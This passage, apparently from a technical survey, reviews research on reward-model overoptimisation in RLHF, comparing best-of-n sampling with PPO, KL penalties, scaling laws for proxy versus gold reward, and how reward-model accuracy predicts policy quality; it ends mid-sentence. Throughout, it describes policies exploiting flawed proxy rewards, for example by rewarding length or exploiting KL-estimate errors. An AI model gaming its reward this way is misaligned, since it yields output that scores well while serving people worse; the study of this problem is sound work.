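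In this experiment, the reward model produced the larger gain without any policy training or KL penalty. This is probably the most direct human evidence in the early literature that a reward model can improve output without a penalty term. But best-of-n still limits how far the output can move from the original model. It can only select a response that appears among the n samples, so no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. The choice of n therefore limits the KL distance, which comes to 3.2 nats for n = 64.

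The three-response example from earlier shows how much this can matter. With the flawed reward model, the highest true reward for any β was 0.41. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model would choose the good response B 98% of the time and C less than 2% of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.92. This is because C rarely appears among 16 samples, and how far the reward model scores it above B makes no difference. C would be chosen more often as n grows. With n = 1,000, it would be chosen 63% of the time, and the expected true reward would fall to −2.2.

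Nakano and colleagues suggested several other reasons why best-of-n did better. Making 64 attempts uses far more computation when answering. The web is unpredictable, and a model that makes many attempts can visit more sites and judge afterwards which search went well. PPO also requires tuning. The reward model's training data came mainly from supervised and best-of-n policies, which may have made it more robust to best-of-n than to PPO. The experiment can't separate this effect of the reward model from the effects of the methods themselves.

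The gap may also depend on how well each model was tuned. The team closed much of the initial gap between the supervised and PPO models by choosing the supervised model's training length and sampling temperature more carefully.

Stiennon and colleagues got a different result in a related comparison of summaries. Labellers judged best-of-n and PPO outputs to be of similar quality when the policies had the same average reward, although the PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model in KL. The greater distance did not in itself noticeably lower quality, and average reward was the better guide to it. The two findings are compatible if WebGPT's best-of-64 answers received higher rewards than its PPO answers.

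The summarisation result also suggests that errors as large and rare as the one on C were not common in the summarisation reward models. In the three-response example, best-of-16 and a penalised policy can both have an average proxy reward of 1.04, but the true reward is then 0.92 for best-of-16 and about 0.07 for the penalised policy. If such errors had been common, labellers should have seen a difference between the two methods at equal reward. They didn't, at least in the range where both methods could reach it.

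### Changing the penalty with the reward model fixed

To test the penalty directly, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier reward model with different values of β, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the reference ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further, labellers preferred their summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. Published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats were long, low-quality and full of oddities, but still gave the rough gist of the post.

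The paper also lists the KL distance that several individual runs reached:

| Reward model | Model size | β | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Earlier version | 1.3 billion | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Earlier version | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Final version | 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| Final version | 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 14.0 |

Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the distance by five. The approximation for weak tilts, in which the distance is proportional to 1/β², predicts a factor of four. That is surprisingly close given that the approximation was derived for much smaller moves, though these are single runs. In practice, an ordinary-looking adjustment to β greatly changes how far the policy moves. The last two rows also show that the same β can lead to different distances when the models change.

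Because the reward model stayed the same, the rise and fall in labellers' preference can be attributed to how strongly each policy optimised it. The experiment supports limiting optimisation at some point, before the policy loses the quality it has gained. It gives no reason to think that the KL penalty also raises the quality this reward model can deliver.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test of this kind in the InstructGPT study, on a much wider range of tasks. They varied β and had people rate the resulting policies from 1 to 7. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

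The two ends of this range probably failed for different reasons. At β = 2, a hundred times the default, the penalty is so strong that the policy should behave much like the SFT model it started from. The poor rating there fits with a KL penalty producing no gain by itself. At β = 0, no penalty limited the reward model's influence, and people still disliked the output. The gain in human ratings thus depended on having a KL penalty weak enough for the policy to still optimise the reward.

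This is stronger evidence for an explicit penalty than the summarisation sweep, because people rated a policy with β at exactly zero and the pretraining term still restrained that policy. But the study reports ratings against β, not KL distance, so it doesn't show whether an unpenalised run that stopped sooner would have done as well. Also, because the best β depends on the scale of the reward, the values of 0.02 for InstructGPT and 0.05 for the summarisation models don't show that one task needs less restraint than the other.

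Implementation can also change the effect of a given β. Huang and colleagues warn against leaving dropout on during PPO. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the same response gets a different probability each time the model evaluates it, which makes the KL penalty unreliable.

### Pretraining text as a second restraint

The third term in InstructGPT's objective rewards the policy for assigning high probability to samples of GPT-3's original training text:

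$$J(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Here J is the usual reward minus the KL penalty, and γ sets the strength of the new term. Ouyang and colleagues used γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time.

The pretraining term and the KL penalty both discourage the policy from drifting, but they act on different text. The penalty is an average over the policy's own responses to customers' prompts, so it hardly constrains what the policy does with other kinds of text. The pretraining term acts on that other text. This may be why adding it recovered most of the losses on other benchmarks, while raising the KL coefficient β did not, even with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy.

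Adding the pretraining term did not change labellers' preferences much, and their ratings hardly depended on the exact value of its coefficient γ. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, the larger models did slightly worse with the term than without it. The term also made training more stable and less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

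Removing the KL penalty lowered ratings even when the pretraining term remained, while removing the pretraining term had little effect when the KL penalty remained. A general pull towards the original model's behaviour therefore seems not to be enough. The KL penalty improved ratings by limiting how far the policy's answers moved from the original model's on the kind of prompts raters were judging, which was also the kind the reward model scored.

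### How the reward rises with distance

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic and explored updating the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh human feedback. They reported that this efficiently improved both their datasets and their models. The improvement can't be credited to any one part of the procedure, since the comparisons, the reward model and the policy all changed together. In principle, the procedure addresses the same weakness as a KL penalty, but it does so by training the reward model on the text that the policy now writes instead of limiting how far the policy moves.

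The square-root relation between training reward and KL distance described earlier comes from this study. If the relation holds, a policy that has gained one unit of reward by 4 nats will have gained two by 16 nats and three by 36. The first unit takes 4 nats, the second 12 and the third 20, so each additional unit moves the policy further into unfamiliar output than the one before.

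## How true quality rises and falls with distance from the starting model

The square-root relation describes the reward that the policy trains on, but not how true quality changes over the same distance. Measuring that with human raters would be very expensive, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly, so each would need many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold reward instead. Its curves are a standard reference for how far a policy can usefully be optimised against a given reward model. The paper also tested the KL penalty, which performed poorly.

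### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study as the "gold" model, whose scores stood in for true quality. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They optimised the policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and measured the gold reward throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. Except in one sweep, the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the KL distance only measures how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

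One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top-scoring answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model also rated a wrong answer above the right one. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

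Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the gold model's scores may differ from people's judgements. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that a human rater would catch.

### Two curves and their peaks

For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so a change twice as large costs four times as many nats. Gao and colleagues therefore describe reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance. After trying several formulas they settled on one for each method:

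$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients a and b come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods and between reward models. When b = 0, both formulas give a straight line in d, which is the square-root relation again. When b is positive, the line eventually bends down.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which vanishes at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b log d − b, which vanishes when log d = a/b − 1, so that d = exp(a/b − 1). Putting these values back into the formulas gives the height of each peak and the cost of missing it:

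| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain entirely lost at | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |
| Shortfall at half the peak's KL | 9% | 5% |
| Shortfall at twice the peak's KL | 17% | 8% |

The last three rows hold for any positive a and b. If the formula for reinforcement learning is right, setting the KL budget at half or double the ideal value loses 5% to 8% of the available gain. A modest improvement in the reward model's coefficient, b, has a larger effect. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the peak is at 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.79. Lowering b by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak to 41 nats and raises the gold reward there by 25%, to 2.24.

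Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would make the slope finite, but this version extrapolated considerably worse.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves

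The best-of-n distance, log n − (n−1)/n, can be derived from the ranks of responses. Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original model's responses that score below it. A single random response from the original model is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio in the KL divergence is log n + (n−1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

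For n = 16 the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. The corresponding values of d are 1.35 and 2.43, so taking about 60 times as many samples less than doubles d. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning in settings such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to move as far.

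The calculation assumes that no two samples tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound in general. If a model has two equally likely outputs, a policy that always chooses the better one is only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats away, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-response example, best-of-16 moves the policy 1.19 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. Long answers usually meet this condition because any exact wording is very improbable, but the formula overstates how far the model has moved on prompts that call for a yes or a no.

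### What shifts the curve

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies gave better gold rewards. In the PPO runs, the coefficient a was the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Under the formula, proxies of all these sizes therefore improve the policy at about the same rate at first, but larger ones keep improving it for longer. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed with size, smoothly enough to predict the peak for an untested size.

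Gao and colleagues connect a and b to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then a gain of one unit in proxy reward brings, on average, a gain in true reward of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. This kind of error lowers a by making the curve less steep, but it can't explain the fall, because half of a larger gain is still larger. The paper attributes the fall mainly to responses that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. On this reading, b measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar text, and a larger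 reward model fails less. The experiment doesn't test this interpretation directly, but the interpretation is consistent with b being the only coefficient that changed in the PPO runs.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b followed no clean formula as the data grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. To check whether the small datasets had provided too few training steps, the researchers trained on 2,000 comparisons four times over. The validation loss fell only from 0.686 to 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing, and the gold reward didn't change. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better policy. The 2,000-comparison threshold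 may not be general. Larger proxies did not reach it with noticeably less data, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI. The researchers thought this might be an artefact of their set-up.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

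They tried only two policy sizes, though, and a recent study found a different pattern. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using DPO on fresh pairs of stories throughout training. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and wrote a verdict, and their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model of the same kind. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 of about 460, and that of a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. Two smaller policies were near their highest gold ratings at the end of training. With a judge that gave its verdict straight away, larger policies reached higher gold ratings at every size tested.

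The two studies don't strictly conflict, because policies can be at different KL distances after the same number of training steps. The larger policies in the newer study may have moved further by a given step, although in Gao and colleagues' runs the larger policy had moved less. The newer study does show that a policy's size can affect how soon training should stop, at least with some reward models.

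Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what would happen if people labelled fresh comparisons during training and the reward model learned from them. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model as good as the first was at the start. Each stage then begins a new curve, and the final gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

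If a run would have ended at its peak with one reward model, using k reward models in successive stages multiplies its gain by 1 + log k, or about 1.7 for two models. The study did not test this extrapolation, which assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The extrapolation must fail once the stages become very short.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

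Ouyang and colleagues' human ratings do not show whether a policy trained without the penalty could do as well if training stopped sooner. Gao and colleagues provide relevant evidence from their one sweep of the penalty, in which they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size with several values of β and compared the gold rewards at equal KL distance.

The gold reward depended only on the distance from the starting model, not on the strength of the KL penalty. Runs with a strong penalty settled partway along the curve, while runs with a weak penalty or none continued further along the same curve. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

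The proxy reward did depend on β, with penalised runs scoring higher than unpenalised ones at the same KL distance. The closed-form solution helps explain this, because the optimal policy for a given β has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at its distance. Training with the penalty optimises towards that policy, while training without it can move the model further from its starting point through changes that don't raise the proxy reward. But the extra proxy reward came with no measurable increase in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. The team therefore used no penalty in their other experiments.

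Taken at face value, this result counts against the idea that the KL penalty itself improves quality. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default settings for PPO. The sweep covered only one policy size and one proxy size. Even in runs without a penalty, PPO's own limit on each update makes the distance from the original model grow much more slowly. The researchers didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

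Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with reference resets also show that the reward model alone doesn't determine the relation between proxy and gold reward. They used the KL term differently and on a different task, so their results don't contradict the earlier sweep. But the results do make it risky to conclude that no form of KL regularisation can improve on early stopping.

In practice, early stopping also requires knowing when to stop, and someone training a real model can't see the gold reward at every step as Gao and colleagues could. A KL penalty has the advantage that the run settles by itself, at a distance that β influences. But choosing β still takes some evidence about where quality peaks, and a developer could use the same evidence to choose a stopping point.

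### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues left a gap where the amount of preference data should enter their formulas. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law to fill it. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the greatest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

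The law comes from a simplified model of training. There is a large stock of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable as answers. The reference policy chooses among the suitable ones without any knowledge of their rewards, and the trained policy chooses after seeing the M comparisons. For any way of using the comparisons, the expected gain over the reference policy, Δ, then satisfies

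$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds Δ twice, once by the budget and once by the data. The first half uses a general inequality that limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. The inequality then gives, for every positive number t,

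$$t\,\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound tightest, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This upper bound on the rise in true reward is the same expression as the rise in training reward under a weak tilt, and it holds even for a policy chosen with exact knowledge of every true reward.

The second half ignores the budget and bounds the gain by the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, the policy can choose the response with the highest reward among these 2pM or so. The highest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, and the same minimisation over t, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives the ceiling σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both ceilings apply, so the gain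 can't exceed the lower one.

A policy can come close to this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues use the M comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses completely, comparing every pair. The policy then draws about e^K suitable ones at random and answers with the highest-ranked. Because the ranking covers only about √(2M) responses, the gain may fall short of the ceiling by a factor of up to about √2. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law if there is enough data to average them out.

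In the experiment, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, provided the gold labels. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the reference policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The training data contained 300,000 comparisons, made up of 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 user prompts. The researchers trained ten versions of each proxy on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. They evaluated each version on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

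For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form (constant) + (constant) × √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for one in M. The returns to more data clearly diminish very fast. The evidence for the square root in the proposed √log M law is much weaker, since a curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M is almost a linear function of log M, so distinguishing them reliably would take a wider range of data. The good fit down to 600 comparisons also makes a threshold near 2,000 unlikely with these newer models.

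M has a narrower meaning in this experiment than in the theory. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts, so collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

The experiment also did not train a policy. The team used best-of-n and also reweighted the same 8,192 samples by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the optimal policy for the penalised objective. Both methods can only choose among responses that the reference policy already produces. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work. Until someone does that work, the law is best treated as a well-supported account of selection when a model judges quality.

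### What a hundred times more data buys

The law is still useful for seeing how reward data and the KL budget depend on each other. The logarithm of 3,000 is 8.0, and the logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6. The table gives √min(log M, K) for budgets of the same two sizes:

| | 3,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 8.0 nats | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Budget of 12.6 nats | 2.83 | 3.55 |

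Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the possible gain by 26%, but only if the KL budget also grows by 4.6 nats. The extra data doesn't help if the policy must stay within 8 nats, and a larger budget doesn't help with only 3,000 comparisons. Whichever change comes second therefore appears to produce the whole improvement, so the credit depends on the order of the changes, as in the three-response example. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million comparisons, would add a further 17%.

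These percentages come from the law alone, and would change if we included the fitted curves' constant term or the fraction p. For instance, if each comparison helps with only one prompt in a hundred, the theoretical ceiling rises by 45% between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons. The lower left cell is probably too high for a real reward model, because the law's ceiling flattens once the data is exhausted, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold rewards went on to fall. A policy that uses 12.6 nats against a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons could well end up worse than one that stops at 8 nats.

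### Why equal KL distance is not equal optimisation

KL distance is a good measure of optimisation when a system only selects among the reference model's responses. If the system keeps sampling until it gets a response from some favoured set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the reference model, so each additional nat means being e ≈ 2.7 times as selective. KL distance is a less reliable measure for reinforcement learning, which doesn't only select. A policy that learned to open every answer with a phrase the reference model uses once in a thousand answers would have moved further than best-of-1,000 does, but its answers might be no better or worse than before.

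Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward, both as the reward rose and as it fell. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, so its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each step from wherever the previous one ended, and without a penalty its KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A distance of 10 nats therefore represents a great deal of optimisation for best-of-n but much less for PPO, so a chart of gold reward against KL tends to make PPO look inefficient. OpenAI adds that best-of-n uses few nats but soon needs a lot of computation, so reinforcement learning is the practical choice for large amounts of optimisation.

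PPO's extra distance seems to come from the way it searches for a solution rather than from the penalised objective itself. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n approaches the best possible policy for its KL budget. An exact solution of the KL-regularised problem would then use about as few nats as best-of-n does.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike than when plotted against distance from the starting model. Both methods directly increase proxy reward, so it is arguably the fairer measure of how much each has optimised. The similarity agrees with the labellers' judgements of summaries at equal average reward. However, PPO at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and later reached a higher peak gold reward.

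Even comparing two policies at the same KL distance can mislead. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports large differences in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect. It also notes that a policy trained against a KL estimate can learn to exploit errors in that estimate, much as it can exploit a reward model. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it never optimises against a measured KL.

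A KL budget is meant to limit how often the policy writes text that the reward model can't judge, but distance from the SFT model is only a rough guide to that. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured it more directly. They modelled which tokens could follow which in the reward model's training data, and sorted the policy's responses by whether they contained a token that this data didn't support. They paired responses with ones from the initial model and compared the proxy reward model's preferences with those of a gold model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

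Their training method lowers the estimated value only of unsupported tokens, and in their experiments it prevented overoptimisation better than the alternatives they tried. A KL penalty, by contrast, is the same for two responses that are equally improbable under the SFT model and equally probable under the policy, even if the reward model scores one reliably and the other very unreliably.

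## Whether a better reward model produces a better policy

In the gold-reward experiments, larger reward models trained on more comparisons produced better policies, as judged by another reward model. Studies that test the trained policies on ordinary benchmarks, or that compare many reward models of different accuracy, have found a weaker connection. One reward model can be clearly better than another at choosing among finished responses, yet improve the policy trained on it only slightly more.

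### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in policy training. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, an SFT model based on Llama 2, and tested each trained policy on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model averaged 56.8 points.

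Preference data had the largest effect, with average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets used for DPO training. Using PPO instead of DPO added 0.7 points on average across five datasets, and 1.2 on the best of them, UltraFeedback. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one then added 0.6 points. Mixing extra maths and coding prompts into policy training lowered the average by 0.4.

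This ranking probably understates the importance of the reward model. In PPO, the preference labels affect the policy only through the reward model, so better labels are one way to improve it. PPO with 13-billion-parameter reward models trained on four of the datasets, each with 60,908 comparisons, gave averages from 57.3 to 62.2. That 4.9-point range is eight times the gain from the larger reward model, though the reward model may not account for all of it because the prompts also changed with the dataset. The labels also seemed to matter more than the quality of the responses being compared. DPO on subsets of UltraFeedback with responses from strong, middling and weak models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

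To compare reward models directly, the team trained one of each size on UltraFeedback and another of each size on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 comparisons. They scored all four on *RewardBench* (2024), a set of response pairs in which one response is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. They then used each reward model for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO. The table shows the gains over the SFT model, along with results on two individual benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 model judges a response to be better than a baseline model's.

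| Reward model | RewardBench | Average gain, best-of-16 | Average gain, PPO | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best-of-16 | AlpacaEval 2, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 46.0 | 46.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 22.3 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 26.7 |
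| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 31.6 |

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the best reward model brought nearly twice the gain of the worst with best-of-16 sampling, but with PPO all four reward models brought gains of between 4.8 and 6.0 points. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the PPO policy with the lowest average score. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so differences of less than a point may be noise.

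### Why the gains shrank

Some of the shrinkage comes from how the averages were calculated. The best-of-16 average covers only benchmarks with long written answers, while the PPO average also includes tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge where none of the preference training changed scores much.

Comparing the methods on individual benchmarks is fairer. On GSM8K, best-of-16 gained 14 to 22 points and PPO gained 5 to 12, but on AlpacaEval 2, PPO gained 21 to 27 points and best-of-16 gained 14 to 17. PPO moved the policy a long way towards responses that GPT-4 prefers but did less for correct arithmetic, so it was not simply a weaker way of using the same reward models.

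Best-of-16 applies the reward model to the test question itself, where it only has to pick a good answer from 16 attempts. PPO has to use training prompts to change the policy in a way that carries over to new questions. The choice of prompts mattered for maths. When Ivison and colleagues trained on prompts from GSM8K's own training set, both 70-billion-parameter reward models brought large improvements, and the best policy reached 62%. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with maths prompts than with the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on.

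The reward model may also be less reliable on what a PPO policy writes. Best-of-16 moves the output at most 1.84 nats from the SFT model, while PPO has no such limit. When the team trained their best policy for three passes through the prompts instead of one, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its GSM8K score peaked after the first pass. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a minimum length, peaked halfway through the first pass. This looks like overoptimisation that harms some abilities and not others. The study didn't test how much each of these explanations contributes.

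### A larger reward model with a weaker penalty

The PPO runs in the table also differed in their KL penalty. Runs with the 13-billion-parameter reward models used β = 0.05, and those with the 70-billion-parameter ones used β = 0.0325. Ivison and colleagues based this choice on a sweep in the paper's appendix, in which they trained policies against the two UltraFeedback reward models with β between 0.025 and 0.05. As β fell, the average score dropped sharply with the smaller reward model but held up with the larger one, which gave its best results at a lower β.

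The larger reward model therefore helped partly by allowing a weaker KL penalty, which a comparison at β = 0.05 alone would have missed. The best β might also have differed partly because the team did not normalise the rewards, so the reward models' scores could have been on different scales.

The best β also depended on the benchmark. The lowest β gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 scores but lowered GSM8K scores. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback and judged AlpacaEval 2, so stronger optimisation could raise the win rate while the policy got worse at maths.

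### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, a small language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the researchers varied the accuracy of these models by stopping their training at different points. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality, and 44% to 70% for completeness. PPO used β = 0.3 and stopped if the KL distance passed 20. On all three tasks and at all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

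The evidence for a general paradox is weak. The models that judged the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, no better than the best reward models in the experiment. The researchers also picked the top results from many combinations of reward model and training length. Only one reward model per task can be the most accurate, so the best policy could easily come from another one by chance. They also found no consistent mechanism. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher rewards for relevance but lower rewards for completeness. It also led to a smaller KL distance for relevance but a larger one for factuality.

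Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a better design for measuring how much accuracy matters. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated what share of the possible gain the proxy delivered:

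$$\frac{\text{gold reward after training on the proxy} - \text{gold reward at the start}}{\text{gold reward after training on the gold reward} - \text{gold reward at the start}}$$

The rank correlation between each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but proxies of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different shares. Under PPO, the policy from the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52. This measure would be 1 if that policy were always the best and 0.5 if it were always second, while choosing among the nine proxies at random would give about 0.31.

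The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a worse one, while for PPO they compared a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model's ability to tell good responses from very good ones matters more. Using more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

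A reward model's accuracy on one kind of prompt may be a poor predictor of success on another. With best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with success on maths, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of at most 0.34. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and success on maths was only 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

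Randomly flipping labels is a convenient way to degrade a reward model, but real reward models also have systematic faults, such as a bias towards long answers. A policy can exploit a systematic fault much more easily than random noise, so the link between reward model accuracy and policy quality could be weaker in practice than in this experiment.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Accuracy and best-of-n depend only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the effect of this difference.

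They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward. Reward variance measures how widely the reward model spreads its scores over the responses that a given policy is likely to write. For a prompt x it is

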